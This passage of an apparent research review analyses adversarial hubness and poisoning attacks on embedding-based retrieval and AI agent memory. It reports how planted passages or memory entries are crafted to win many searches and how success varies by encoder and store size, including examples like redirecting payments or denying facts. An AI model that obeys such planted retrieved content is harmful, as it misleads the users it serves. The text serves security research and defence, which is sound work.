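The most striking result is for images. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* tests encoders that put pictures, sounds and text in one space, so that a caption can retrieve a picture. The attacker has the encoder and 100 sample captions, and alters a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. The photograph is then added to a gallery of 5,000 images, which is searched with 25,000 captions. With the ImageBind encoder, the altered photograph ranked first for 21,136 captions on average over 100 trials. The strongest natural hub among the unaltered images ranked first for 102.

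The correct image ranked first for 48.4% of captions before the attack and 10.9% after it. It was in the top ten almost as often as before (81.0% before, 79.8% after), since one extra image pushes the others down by at most one place. An agent that reads ten entries would lose very little useful content to a hub like this. The danger is that it would also read the planted entry, which was in the top ten for 99% of captions.

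The image result is not a good guide to text, because the attack benefits from a gap between image and text embeddings. In ImageBind, two random texts have a mean cosine of 0.219, but an image and a random text average 0.014. By the identity in the first section, texts with a mean cosine of 0.219 should have an average cosine of about $\sqrt{0.219}=0.47$ with their own mean direction, and the measured value for the captions is 0.454. A caption's correct image scores 0.311 on average. The altered image scored 0.392, so it could beat the correct image while still short of the 0.454 that the mean direction itself would score. This is close to the case in the simplified model where queries cluster around one direction and ordinary entries have almost no component along it, which strongly favours the attacker.

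Searching for images with an image removes the gap, and the hub did far worse in that setting. It ranked first for only 5.5% of queries on ImageBind and for between 4% and 20% across four encoders. It still made the top ten for 87.7% of queries on ImageBind, but the gallery held only 200 pictures, so ten results were a twentieth of it. The pictures were also all of birds, so the result falls well short of showing that a hub can win unrelated searches.

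The researchers also made concept-specific hubs, again without any defence. (Score calibration, covered in a later section, stops most of the universal hubs.) Images aimed at captions containing a chosen word reached the top ten for 61.7% of those captions and for only 0.7% of unrelated ones. Images aimed at clusters of similar captions (about 25 each on average) ranked first for every target caption but also reached the top ten for 18.4% of unrelated ones.

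*When Global Gating Is Enough* found no vectors that rank highly for one subject alone, but the word-based result indicates that they exist in ImageBind, even without centring. This doesn't settle the previous section's disagreement for text, where there is no gap between images and captions.

### Nine text encoders

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2025), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, ran a much broader test on text, with nine encoders and all 8.8 million MS MARCO passages. In their attack, GASLITE, the attacker has a copy of the encoder and, for attacks on many queries, a sample of the target queries, but can't read the collection. Every planted passage must contain a fixed hostile message, and the attack succeeds on a query if a planted passage ranks in the top ten.

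In the single-query poisoning test, each of 50 queries had its own planted passage, which ranked first on all nine encoders. A crude baseline that needs no access to the encoder reached the top ten for 31% to 96% of queries across encoders. With one passage per subject instead, the same baseline reached the top ten for 0% of queries on eight of the nine encoders.

The concept-specific hubs targeted eight subjects, including Harry Potter, mortgages and vaccines. The attacker saw half of the MS MARCO queries on each subject, and the other half served as the test. For universal hubs, the attacker saw 25,000 random queries, and the test used about 7,000 others. The table gives success rates in percent. Its last column shows a hypothetical attack explained below.

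| Encoder | Score | One subject, 1 passage | One subject, 10 passages | Any subject, 100 passages | Any subject, 100 ideal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | dot product | 99.9 | 100 | 93.6 | 96.1 |
| Contriever-MS | dot product | 99.2 | 99.9 | 53.9 | 62.0 |
| Arctic | cosine | 51.4 | 79.0 | 18.6 | 81.1 |
| E5 | cosine | 42.6 | 70.4 | 9.5 | 47.1 |
| ANCE | dot product | 29.2 | 61.0 | 12.9 | 39.0 |
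| mMPNet | dot product | 24.7 | 55.6 | 5.7 | 18.5 |
| GTR-T5 | cosine | 17.0 | 45.0 | 3.4 | 11.5 |
| MiniLM | cosine | 12.4 | 37.9 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| aMPNet | cosine | 5.0 | 26.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

A single passage aimed at queries on any subject had a 0% success rate against most encoders. Ben-Tov and Sharif report 5% to 20% success for most models with 100 passages, which is a little generous, since only four of the nine models fall in that range and three fall below it.

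The 100 passages are still hubs in the statistical sense. On E5 they reached about 660 of the test queries, or at least six or seven each on average. An ordinary passage in a collection this large appears in the top ten for an average of about 0.008 test queries, so a planted one appears roughly 800 times as often. But a planted passage still reaches only about one test query in a thousand on average, which is far from winning searches on every subject.

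In the concept-specific attack, by contrast, ten planted passages, about one in every 900,000 passages, reached more than half of the test queries on six of the nine encoders. When the top hundred results counted, they reached nearly every query on all nine, so choosing a large k increases exposure. The attack also worked on queries that did not closely resemble the attacker's sample. For the 30% of queries least similar to it, success fell only from 64% to 57% for iPhones and from 72% to 59% for mortgages.

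In the first of two smaller, more realistic experiments, Ben-Tov and Sharif loaded the seven Harry Potter novels into OpenWebUI, a chat application that searches a user's documents, and added the ten Potter passages they had already made for MiniLM. The application cut the documents into chunks, which often mixed a planted passage with ordinary text. For 20 questions about Harry, a planted passage still reached the top three results 65% of the time, and 35% of the answers turned negative about him. The hostile message alone reached the top three for 5% of questions and changed no answers. The test was small, but the attack clearly worked without the original collection.

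The second experiment tested whether relevant entries crowd out a hub, as the simplified model suggests they should. A concept-specific hub always competes with such entries. The researchers added 200 passages promoting real phone brands to MS MARCO, along with ten planted passages for an invented brand. The relevant competitors offered little protection on E5, where the invented brand appeared in the top ten for 76% of questions from people looking to buy a phone. Ten plain copies of its advertisement appeared in the top ten for none of these questions.

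### Is the obstacle the text or the geometry?

The previous section left open whether any text can produce the ideal vector. Ben-Tov and Sharif's hypothetical "perfect" attack helps to answer this. It skips the text and inserts vectors located exactly at the means of the query groups, then measures how many queries they win. If even these vectors fail, a better way of finding texts won't rescue the attack. If they succeed and the real passages don't, the geometry permits the attack and the difficulty lies in finding a text that lands in the right place. (The mean isn't always the best position, so the result is a strong reference point and not a strict upper limit.)

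Encoders differ sharply on this test. On Arctic, 100 ideal vectors would reach 81% of queries on any subject, while real passages reached 19%. On E5 the figures are 47% and 10%. These two encoders owe much of their apparent safety to the difficulty of finding suitable text, and a stronger attack could erode it. On MiniLM and aMPNet the ideal vectors themselves reach about 1%, so the geometry seems to rule out a broad attack with this many entries. For concept-specific hubs, real passages achieved most of the ideal success on every encoder. Good text is evidently easier to find when the target queries have a meaning in common. (The next section asks whether anisotropy explains the differences between encoders.)

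It is also harder for one text to win many searches in a larger collection. In the simplified model with $D=100$, a universal hub needs a mean cosine of about 0.80 to make the top ten among 8.8 million entries, compared with 0.09 among 1,000. The model therefore predicts that single passages would fail on MS MARCO for most encoders, so their failure there isn't evidence that a personal memory is safe.

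There is little direct evidence on the effect of collection size, and it is mixed. GASLITE passages prepared on MS MARCO did notably better on collections of financial questions and scientific claims. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute this to the narrower subject matter, but these collections are also far smaller, with about 58,000 and 5,000 entries, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. In the 2023 tests on Contriever, fifty passages prepared on Natural Questions were retrieved for every query in a collection of 5.2 million entries but for only 70% in one of 8,674, the opposite of the model's prediction. However, the smaller collection, ArguAna, is unusual because its queries are whole arguments averaging 193 words, and Contriever's dot-product score doesn't meet the model's assumption that embeddings have equal length.

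### Encoders built from large language models

Most of the encoders above are small and several years old. In 2026, Li and colleagues tested newer ones built from large language models, alongside Contriever-MS and another older encoder, BGE-M3. The attacker again had the encoder and sample queries, and targeted queries in general. The table shows the percentage of test queries for which one of fifty planted passages reached the top twenty. Each HotpotQA question needs facts from two Wikipedia passages.

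| Encoder | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever-MS | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| DIVER | 20.7 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| Linq | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9 | 10.1 | 24.1 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| ReasonIR | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| GTE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The newer encoders look much safer, and larger ones may be safer still. In the Qwen3 family, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 25% for the smallest version to 11% for the largest. But the rate also depends heavily on the queries. For Linq, it was 0.7% on MS MARCO and 44% on HotpotQA.

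Li and colleagues' results are better read as a lower bound on attack success than as the worst-case upper bound they describe. Their attacker has full access to the encoder, but they searched for text with HotFlip, the older method used in the 2023 attack, which GASLITE easily outperforms. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison with one passage per subject, the older attack reached 17% of queries on E5 and GASLITE reached 43%. On Contriever, the rates were 2% and nearly 100%. A low rate in the table could therefore mean either that an encoder resists hubs or that HotFlip failed to find an effective passage.

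This matters most for GTE, whose perfect record nobody has explained, partly because its developers haven't published the details of its training. Inserting ideal vectors would show whether its geometry is responsible. Until then, a developer shouldn't assume that other GTE models are as resistant. Ten GASLITE passages reached 53% of queries on a chosen subject in GTE-ModernBERT, a much smaller encoder from the same family. They reached 43% on the smallest Qwen3 encoder and 20% on Stella, which is also built from a language model, so the newer designs are clearly not immune to concept-specific hubs.

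### When the attacker doesn't have the encoder

So far the attacker has always had the encoder's weights. Without them, attacks on text mostly fail. Zhong and colleagues found that passages made for Contriever reached under 0.5% of queries on Contriever-MS, and that passages did not transfer at all between unrelated encoders. Li and colleagues tried every pairing of their eight encoders on three data sets, and success stayed below 1%. GASLITE's passages transferred to some extent between related encoders, such as E5 and Arctic, which was trained from E5, but less well when aimed at a wide range of queries.

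The same pattern is stronger for images. A hub prepared jointly on three encoders ranked first for 77% of captions on ImageBind, which was not one of the three, but ImageBind took its image component from one of them. On two less closely related encoders, the same method achieved 0.2% or less. The database company Pinecone has a demonstration image search that uses its own variant of a well-known public encoder. Hubs made on a public version of that encoder reached the top five for 32% of queries.

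An agent developer's choice of encoder partly determines who can attack. MiniLM is public and has been downloaded over 300 million times, so anyone can prepare a passage for it. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the encoder in MongoDB's example configuration for Mem0, is available only through an online service. An attacker could still refine an entry by sending the service many requests and watching how the embeddings change. With 100,000 requests per hub, this method produced images that ranked in the top ten for 15% to 23% of captions, but images allow gradual adjustments that text does not.

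### Which hubs threaten text search?

A single text passage has won searches on every subject only on Contriever and Contriever-MS, where inflated vector length explains much of the result. On the other seven encoders in the GASLITE tests, even 100 passages reached fewer than a fifth of queries. Ten GASLITE passages on one subject reached, on average, at least a fifth of the relevant queries on every encoder that Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked. An attacker usually has little need to reach other subjects. An instruction to redirect a payment is useful only when the agent is handling payments, and someone would be more likely to notice it if it also turned up in requests about flights and recipes. Passages that win many searches on one subject, called concept-specific hubs, are therefore the more serious threat in large text collections.

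A personal memory could change the comparison in either direction. A hundred passages are a negligible share of MS MARCO but would make up a tenth of a memory with 1,000 entries, so an attacker may have to manage with one or two. But according to the simplified model, one might be enough in a store that small. The small collections in these experiments covered birds, finance, science or debating, and none resembles a user's mixture of travel plans, project decisions and family news. Anisotropy should help an attacker most when there is one universal hub in a small, varied store, which these experiments did not test.

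## Are more anisotropic encoders easier to attack?

More anisotropic encoders tend to be easier to attack when one planted entry has to reach many queries. When the attacker only wants to crowd the results for a single query, the most and least anisotropic encoders are about equally exposed. Each comparison covers only a few encoders, and none establishes that anisotropy causes the difference.

Ben-Tov and Sharif, Wang and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all compared their attack results with the anisotropy of the encoders they attacked. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) attacked one query at a time, with a defence in place, on five encoders ranging from nearly isotropic to highly anisotropic. They had already used these encoders in *When Global Gating Is Enough* to test a check that rejects hubs before they enter the store.

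| Comparison | Encoders | Measure of anisotropy | Attacker's goal | Outcome | Are more anisotropic encoders more exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Tov and Sharif | Nine, five of which use cosine | Mean cosine of random text pairs | Reach queries on one subject | 43% of queries on E5, 12% on MiniLM | Yes, with exceptions |
| Wang and colleagues | Several, including E5, Arctic, ANCE, MiniLM and aMPNet | Mean cosine of 5,000 text pairs from LongMemEval | Be retrieved when a trigger phrase appears, without knowing the encoder | Strong on E5, weakest on aMPNet | Yes |
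| Li and colleagues | Seven | Mean cosine of 100,000 passage pairs | Reach queries in general | Correlation of 0.91 on MS MARCO | Yes, on one data set of three |
| Li and colleagues | The same seven | IsoScore | Reach queries in general | Correlations of 0.65, 0.14 and 0.62 | If anything, less exposed |
| Pathak and Sharma | Five | Mean cosine of query pairs, 0.061 to 0.740 | Fill the top ten for one query, despite a defence | 7.6 to 9.3 of ten places | No trend |
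| *When Global Gating Is Enough* | The same five | Cosine between each topic's mean query and the overall mean, 0.47 to 0.96 | Reach queries on one subject, despite a check for hubs | 42% of hubs escaped on E5-large, none on the others | Only the most anisotropic encoder |

### Encoders that use cosine similarity

Ben-Tov and Sharif single out E5 and MiniLM, which both use cosine similarity, so an attacker gains nothing from long vectors. Pairs of random texts have high cosine similarity on E5 and low similarity on MiniLM, and E5 was consistently easier to attack. They suggest this is because queries spread over a wider range of directions take more passages to cover.

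Two encoders are too few to show a trend, but the same paper contains a rough measure of anisotropy for all five cosine encoders. As a control, Ben-Tov and Sharif planted a hostile message on its own and recorded its average cosine with 50 unrelated queries. The table compares that average with the success rates of a GASLITE passage aimed at a subject and of the crude baseline aimed at a single known query.

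| Encoder | Cosine of an unrelated message with a query | One subject, one passage (%) | One known query, crude baseline (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic | 0.17 | 51 | 90 |
| E5 | 0.69 | 43 | 59 |
| GTR-T5 | 0.40 | 17 | 57 |
| MiniLM | 0.02 | 12 | 33 |
| aMPNet | 0.00 | 5 | 33 |

The two encoders with cosines near zero are the hardest to attack, as the hypothesis predicts. But the easiest to attack is Arctic, whose cosine is only 0.17. The correlation between the first two columns of numbers is 0.52, which could easily arise by chance with only five encoders.

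Arctic may not be a real exception. Wang and colleagues list it among the encoders on which random pairs of texts have unexpectedly high cosines. Both measurements can be right if Arctic's queries cluster around one direction and its passages around another. In the simplified model, this arrangement strongly favors an attacker. It would also explain why ideal vectors reached 81% of queries on Arctic and only 47% on E5. This explanation is a guess, because none of these papers reports Arctic's mean cosine between queries.

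Only the comparison by Wang and colleagues uses agent memories. They prepared an attack on one encoder, ran it on another, and counted how often the planted memory ranked first when the query contained the trigger phrase. The attack succeeded more often when the encoder under attack had a higher mean cosine. They think this is because hubs form more easily in a crowded space.

That explanation doesn't fit the attack very well. The planted entry and the query share a phrase, and the attack's design keeps the entry out of all other searches, whereas a hub appears in many. Related encoders might instead respond similarly to the same phrase. Arctic's developers started from E5, for example, so an attack prepared on one should carry over to the other however crowded their embeddings are.

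### The effect of vector length

Ben-Tov and Sharif also conclude that encoders with dot-product scoring are more vulnerable. That conclusion depends almost entirely on Contriever and Contriever-MS, where one passage reached over 99% of the queries on a subject. The average was 27% on the other two dot-product encoders, ANCE and mMPNet, and 26% on the five cosine encoders.

Only some dot-product encoders let a text produce a long vector. In the single-query test, GASLITE passages scored 3.5 on Contriever and the crude baseline scored 1.4. On ANCE the figures were 719 and 710, and even the unrelated hostile message scored 698. Ben-Tov and Sharif leave open why encoders differ so much in this.

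ANCE also fits poorly with the anisotropy hypothesis. If its vectors are all about the same length, these scores suggest that even unrelated texts have a cosine above 0.9, which would make ANCE more anisotropic than E5. Yet one passage on a subject reached fewer queries on ANCE (29%) than on E5 (43%).

Ben-Tov and Sharif filtered out passages with unusually long vectors, which helps to show how much of Contriever's weakness comes from vector length. Ten passages adapted to this filter reached 9.6% of a subject's queries on Contriever-MS, compared with 99.9% for the original attack without the filter. A better-adapted attack might recover some of the loss.

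The second comes from *NONSENSE* (Gupta, 2026), which tested five encoders using cosine similarity, which ignores embedding length. The attacker sees only similarity scores, targets one query at a time, and succeeds if the planted text scores higher than the best relevant passage. Averaged over seven collections, the attack succeeded for 96% of queries on E5, 85% on Contriever, and between 73% and 77% on BGE-base, BGE-M3 and the smallest Qwen3 encoder. So length seems to explain most of Contriever's exposure to hubs, but Contriever is also fairly easy to attack on a single query for some other reason.

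Including Contriever therefore makes a comparison of anisotropy with attack success hard to interpret, and Li and colleagues left it out of theirs.

### Encoders built from language models

That left Li and colleagues with seven encoders, six of them built from large language models. On MS MARCO, the correlation between an encoder's mean cosine and the attack's success rate was 0.91. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, they report no significant correlation with poisoning. The lack of significance is weak evidence against a link, because with seven encoders a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, and the test would probably miss a moderate effect.

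The 0.91 correlation is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.50 to 0.99. It largely reflects the difference between two groups of encoders, four with success rates below 1% and three with rates between 6% and 10%. It is also one of 36 correlations in the analysis, which covers two measures of isotropy, six kinds of disturbance and three data sets. With a p-value of about 0.004, it remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for the six correlations that involve poisoning, but not after a correction for all 36.

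The correlations with IsoScore were 0.65 on Natural Questions, 0.14 on MS MARCO and 0.62 on HotpotQA. Encoders with more evenly spread variance tended to be easier to poison, but none of the correlations was significant.

The signs of both sets of correlations match the simplified model, in which a planted hub benefits from a shared direction and from more effective dimensions. Three non-significant results are weak support for the model, but they are a good reason not to treat anisotropy as a single quantity. All these success rates come from HotFlip, so some of the differences may be due to its text search rather than the geometry.

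### Crowding a single query

Pathak and Sharma studied an attacker who doesn't need a hub. The attacker has the encoder, knows the defence, and adds ten entries close to one target query in a collection of 100,000. In the comparison across encoders, the added entries are vectors rather than texts. The defence checks for entries that many queries would retrieve and for suspicious groups of similar entries.

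When the defence checked entries only one by one, the planted vectors took an average of at least 9.7 of the ten places on every encoder. With the full defence, they still took between 7.6 and 9.3. This number was almost uncorrelated with the mean cosine between queries (correlation 0.06). GTE-large and E5-large have nearly the same mean cosine, 0.719 and 0.740, but the planted vectors took the fewest places on GTE-large and the most on E5-large. MiniLM, with a mean cosine of 0.061, fell between them at 8.3.

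The attack also did better on a broader collection. In the paper's main experiment, which used BGE-large, the attacker kept 7.8 places in a collection of general web text and 4.5 in one of financial and biomedical text. Pathak and Sharma suggest that the broader collection is more isotropic and has more outlying directions where the defence has few reference queries. They conclude that more isotropy favours the attacker.

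The comparison of encoders doesn't support this, since MiniLM is by far the most isotropic and didn't have the worst result. But the comparison is too imprecise to rule it out. The defence's thresholds were rebuilt for each encoder, and the result for BGE-large was 8.8, compared with 4.5 in the main experiment on the same collection. That difference is larger than the whole range of results across the five encoders. The experiment shows that an attacker can crowd a single query at both ends of the anisotropy range, but it can't detect a modest effect of anisotropy in either direction.

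### How both patterns can hold

Suppose that an attacker wants one entry to score well for $m$ queries whose mean pairwise cosine is $c$. The best direction is that of the queries' mean. By the identity in the first section, the entry's average cosine with the queries is then

$$\sqrt{\frac1m+\left(1-\frac1m\right)c}.$$

For a single query this equals 1, whatever the value of $c$. It falls towards $\sqrt c$ as the number of queries grows, so anisotropy matters more when the entry has to serve more queries. The table uses the lowest and highest mean cosines from Pathak and Sharma. Its last row gives the score an entry needs in the simplified model to rank in the top ten among 100,000 unrelated entries, with $D=100$.

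| Queries the entry must serve | Average cosine when $c=0.061$ (MiniLM) | Average cosine when $c=0.740$ (E5-large) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| Score needed for the top ten | 0.41 | 0.84 |

With MiniLM's mean cosine, one entry can serve about eight unrelated queries before its average score drops below the requirement, while with E5-large's mean cosine there is no limit on the number of queries. An attacker targeting one query easily meets the requirement with either encoder, and ten entries close to that query can take all ten places.

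The required score is only as accurate as the model, but it is close to one measured value. For BGE-large, which has a mean cosine of 0.416, the model gives a required score of 0.63. Pathak and Sharma measured about 0.68 for the tenth-best entry in their collection, which includes entries relevant to the query.

### Is anisotropy the cause?

The best evidence that anisotropy itself makes an encoder easier to attack is that the gap between E5 and MiniLM widens as the attacker's goal gets broader. When GASLITE targeted one known query, its passages had a cosine of 0.97 with the query on both encoders and always ranked first. With one passage per subject, the success rate on E5 was 3.5 times that on MiniLM. With 100 passages aimed at any subject, it was about ten times as high, and with ideal vectors, 36 times. The formula above predicts this widening, and general weakness in an encoder would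 not obviously produce it. However, the 100% success rates on single queries can hide differences between the encoders.

There is also evidence from within a single encoder, where differences in training can't explain the result. Pathak and Sharma took 10,200 queries on BGE-large and considered a hypothetical entry placed exactly on each query's embedding. Entries closer to the overall mean would tend to be retrieved for more of the other queries, as expected from the theory. The rank correlation was only 0.21, so closeness to the mean explains a small part of the variation in how many queries retrieve an entry.

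However, E5 is easier to attack even when hubs play no part. Attacks on it had the highest success rate in Gupta's tests, which target one query at a time. Similarly, in the table of cosine encoders above, the encoders rank in almost the same order under the crude single-query baseline as under the attack on a whole subject. Anisotropy isn't needed to reach one query, so something else about these encoders may make them vulnerable to both attacks.

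Another possible explanation is weak competition from relevant passages. Gupta found that on SciFact, a collection of scientific papers, E5 gives a query and its best relevant passage an average cosine of 0.84. Unrelated texts already score about 0.69 and identical texts score 1, so the best relevant passage is about halfway between them. On BGE-base, the best relevant passage scores 0.80 and unrelated queries average 0.36, which puts the passage about two thirds of the way up. These measurements come from different papers and aren't strictly comparable. But if the difference is real, subtracting the mean from E5's embeddings would remove the cone but not the weak competition.

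Anisotropic encoders also seem to be more fragile in general, even when no attacker is involved. In Li and colleagues' results for MS MARCO, mean cosine correlated at 0.91 with the loss of search quality from misspelled queries, 0.92 with the loss from swapping two words, and 0.97 with the loss from replacing a word with a synonym. A training method that produces crowded embeddings might also make the encoder fragile, in which case the correlation with poisoning would be weak evidence about hubs.

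The comparisons are also less independent than their number suggests, because nearly all of them use an E5 encoder as the anisotropic example. An unusual feature of E5's training could therefore account for much of the trend. GTE-large is almost as anisotropic as E5-large, but the two gave very different results. The check in *When Global Gating Is Enough* caught every concept-specific hub on GTE-large but missed 42% on E5-large. In the later paper, a check on individual entries admitted 78% of those aimed at a single query on GTE-large, but 9% on E5-large. If mean cosine were the main cause, two encoders with such similar values should not behave so differently. A developer choosing between them would learn very little about their exposure from that figure alone.

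Researchers also computed cosines between different kinds of text, including random texts, chat histories, passages and queries, and Arctic suggests that this choice can change an encoder's rank. In the simplified model, a universal hub depends on how crowded the queries are. Only Pathak and Sharma measured the mean cosine between queries, and theirs was the one attack that doesn't need a hub.

### Changing the geometry of one encoder

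No published study appears to have changed one encoder's anisotropy and then repeated an attack on retrieval. The closest is *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which found that subtracting the mean from one encoder's embeddings largely undid an attack on a text classifier. It did not test an attacker who adapted to the change.

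Li and colleagues changed the geometry of a retrieval encoder by training the smallest Qwen3 encoder with a penalty on similar embeddings. This cut its mean cosine from 0.801 to 0.139 on a collection of financial questions without reducing search quality there. They tested it on misspelled and reworded queries and found no consistent improvement. On MS MARCO, mean cosine had correlated as strongly with sensitivity to misspellings as with poisoning, so this result is a reason not to assume that either correlation is causal.

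The poisoning attack was not repeated on the retrained encoder, and the result for misspellings may not carry over to it, because misspellings have no obvious connection with the direction that all queries share. An easy test would be to insert ideal vectors into a store built with each version of the encoder. If the vectors were retrieved for far fewer queries on the version with a mean cosine of 0.139, that would be much stronger evidence than any correlation across encoders. Centring the original encoder's embeddings would be a cleaner test, because retraining can change other properties.

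## Does hub exploitation work against agent memory?

Hub exploitation against agent memory is plausible, but there are almost no measurements of it. Several teams have planted entries in an agent's memory and got the agent to retrieve them, but most of their attacks rely on a trigger phrase, a shared subject or a close copy of an existing note rather than on hubs. Only one attack openly targets hubs, and the published abstract of the thesis that describes it reports success without figures.

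### How a memory store differs from a document collection

The clearest difference between agent memory and document collections is size. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) puts a typical user's active memory at 100 to 1,000 entries, while MS MARCO has 8.8 million passages. In the simplified model, a vector on the queries' mean direction reaches the top ten of a 200-entry store once the mean cosine between queries exceeds about 0.04. Even MiniLM, one of the hardest encoders to attack in the document tests, has a mean cosine of 0.061. A small store should therefore considerably raise the risk from a universal hub, provided that some text has an embedding close enough to the mean direction.

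A small store also makes any planted entry more likely to be retrieved by chance, which complicates the evidence. Gowda planted 15 entries modelled on InjecMEM, an attack described below, in stores of different sizes. At least one of them reached the top five for 65% of the target queries in a store of 50 entries and for 7% in a store of 1,000. Picking five entries at random would give about 74% and 7%, so most of the apparent support for the model comes from 15 entries being a large share of a small store. The planted entries did beat chance in stores of 200 to 500 entries, by 16 to 19 percentage points.

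A single user's queries also cover fewer subjects than a search engine's. If someone mostly asks about work and travel, their queries have a higher mean cosine similarity to one another than queries about everything, so one planted entry can be retrieved for more of them. This should increase the risk. But a memory devoted to a few subjects also holds more notes relevant to each query, and these compete with the planted entry for places in the results.

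One of Gowda's experiments tested MINJA, the earlier attack that needs a separate poisoned text for each target question. The planted entries reached the top five results for 14% of target queries in a store of synthetic memories and 58% in a store used for factual questions. Gowda concludes that stores with a uniform subject are more exposed. However, only 82 of the 1,000 entries in the second store were factual passages and the rest were filler on other subjects, so the planted entries may have done well because they had few relevant competitors.

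Rewriting entries should lower the risk, since an entry's embedding depends on its exact wording and the attacker doesn't control the final version. Deduplication should mostly hinder an attacker who plants several near-copies. It should do little against a single hub or a set of entries on different subjects.

Some systems, like the original Mem0, also compare each new fact with similar old entries and may change or delete the old ones. A universal hub would come up in these comparisons unusually often, so it should be more likely to be overwritten than an entry far from everything else. Wang and colleagues designed their planted entry to lie far from ordinary ones, and their attack still succeeded 95% of the time after 40 rounds of dialogue with updating switched on, but nobody has run the same test on a hub.

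Recency weights make a planted entry more likely to be retrieved at first and less likely later. MemoryOS, a system with short-, mid- and long-term stores, puts its most recent exchanges into the prompt whatever their similarity to the query, so a new entry is briefly included even if its embedding is far from the query's. Forgetting removes planted entries slowly. In the same experiments by Wang and colleagues, the attack success rate was still 90% after 40 rounds with forgetting. The effect of importance weights depends on how the system assigns them. A hub with no useful content should score low, but a false "fact" about the user's health might score high.

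Finally, an attacker who needs to influence the agent only once may not need a hub, because an entry in memory has a chance of being retrieved at every query. Gowda calculates that an attack with a 7% retrieval rate has a 95% chance of reaching the prompt at least once within nine sessions of five queries, assuming that queries are independent. Since 7% is no better than chance in that store, the same would be true of any 15 harmless notes.

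### An attack aimed at hubs

In *Hub-based memory poisoning*, a 2026 master's thesis at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, Root tries to degrade an agent's answers without knowing what anyone will ask it. The attacker can't insert entries directly into the database, but knows the conversations already stored there, the type of memory system and its retrieval policy.

The attack selects a limited number of those conversations, choosing the ones closest to the memory's hubs, which Root describes as regions of the embedding space from which many unrelated queries tend to retrieve. The agent then retrieves the selected conversations for a wide range of later queries, and they displace the context it needs. Each entry can fill only one of the k retrieval slots, so displacing much of the context takes several entries.

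The thesis tests the attack on the LongMemEval benchmark in two stages. Stage A inserts vectors directly, which a realistic attacker can't do, so it measures the most damage the geometry would allow if an attacker could place a vector anywhere. Ben-Tov and Sharif used ideal vectors for the same purpose on MS MARCO. Stage B tests whether the attack can achieve the effect with text.

According to the abstract, the attack effectively reduces an agent's overall performance, and the geometry of the embeddings "is itself a vulnerability". Without figures for either stage, we can't tell how large the effect was or how much of it remained after the move from vectors to text.

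A fall in accuracy is also not enough to support the conclusion about geometry, and Root devotes part of the thesis to explaining why. An agent may answer badly because the planted conversations displaced useful ones, or because it relied on their content. Randomly chosen conversations might also do nearly as much harm. If the attack did more harm than the same number of random conversations, and its conversations had much higher k-occurrences, that would be good evidence that hubs were responsible.

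The attacker sees only stored conversations, but future queries determine which entries will be hubs, so the attacker's knowledge may be less useful than it seems. The simplified model showed that an entry at the centre of the store isn't necessarily central for the queries.

An outsider would also have difficulty obtaining a personal assistant's whole history. A shared assistant is a more natural target. Wang and colleagues describe agents in workplace chat channels that build one memory from everyone's messages. Any member of the channel, or anyone who has taken over a member's account, could read much of the history and add to it.

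### Similar damage without hubs

*ER-MIA* (Piehl, Xi and colleagues, 2026) starts from nearly the same position as Root. In one of its two settings, the attacker knows past conversations but not future queries and wants to worsen the agent's answers in general. The attacker plants altered versions of existing memories, some false, some containing instructions and some meaningless.

They tested these on Mem0 and A-MEM, using a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, and LoCoMo, another benchmark of questions about long conversations. In the Mem0 runs for which they report retrieval, the ten results included at least one planted memory for at least 98% of questions. The table shows how much each type of planted memory reduced F1, a measure of how much the wording of the agent's answer overlaps with that of the correct one.

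| Planted version of each memory | Loss of F1, Mem0 (%) | Loss of F1, A-MEM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that there is no information on the subject | 73 | 14 |
| Forceful instruction to deny the facts | 72 | 27 |
| Contradicts the original | 50 | 10 |
| Same words in random order | 38 | 6 |

This attack does not need any single entry that many questions retrieve, although a universal hub could produce similar results. Each altered memory lies close to its original, so a question that retrieves the original will probably retrieve the copy too. The attack should work just as well in a perfectly isotropic space. A near-total retrieval rate and a broad loss of accuracy are therefore not enough to show that an attack exploits hubs, which is why the comparison with random conversations matters so much for Root's thesis.

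The scrambled memories are the most relevant to Root's idea. They can hardly persuade an agent of anything, yet they reduced its F1 on Mem0 by more than a third. Entries may be able to do harm just by displacing genuine memories from the retrieved results. But Piehl and colleagues also suspect Mem0's update step, in which a language model could have changed or deleted genuine memories when similar ones arrived. The experiment doesn't separate this kind of damage from displacement. Mem0's newer algorithm only adds facts, which would rule out such changes and deletions.

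### One entry for a whole subject

*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the published attack on agent memory that comes closest to a concept-specific hub. It assumes an attacker who picks a subject, such as health, and a response that the agent should give to later questions about it. The attacker interacts with the agent once and has the weights of the agent's language model, but has no access to the memory store or the encoder. The planted text covers the subject broadly to try to place its embedding near the subject's centre.

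The researchers filled MemoryOS with synthetic conversations on 19 subjects and planted one interaction. They asked roughly 50 questions about the target subject while conversations on other subjects continued to arrive, and repeated the process ten times. For comparison, they planted an ordinary paragraph on the same subject. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the planted entry reached the prompt, averaged over subjects.

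| Planted text | First question | First 10 questions | First 50 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad text near the subject's centre | 61 | 43 | 35 |
| Ordinary paragraph on the subject | 58 | 25 | 9 |

The two texts started out almost equal. Over the last 40 questions, the broad text still reached the prompt about 34% of the time and the ordinary paragraph only 5%, if the figures are plain averages. Tian and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing number of entries on the subject, which presumably included the test questions and their answers.

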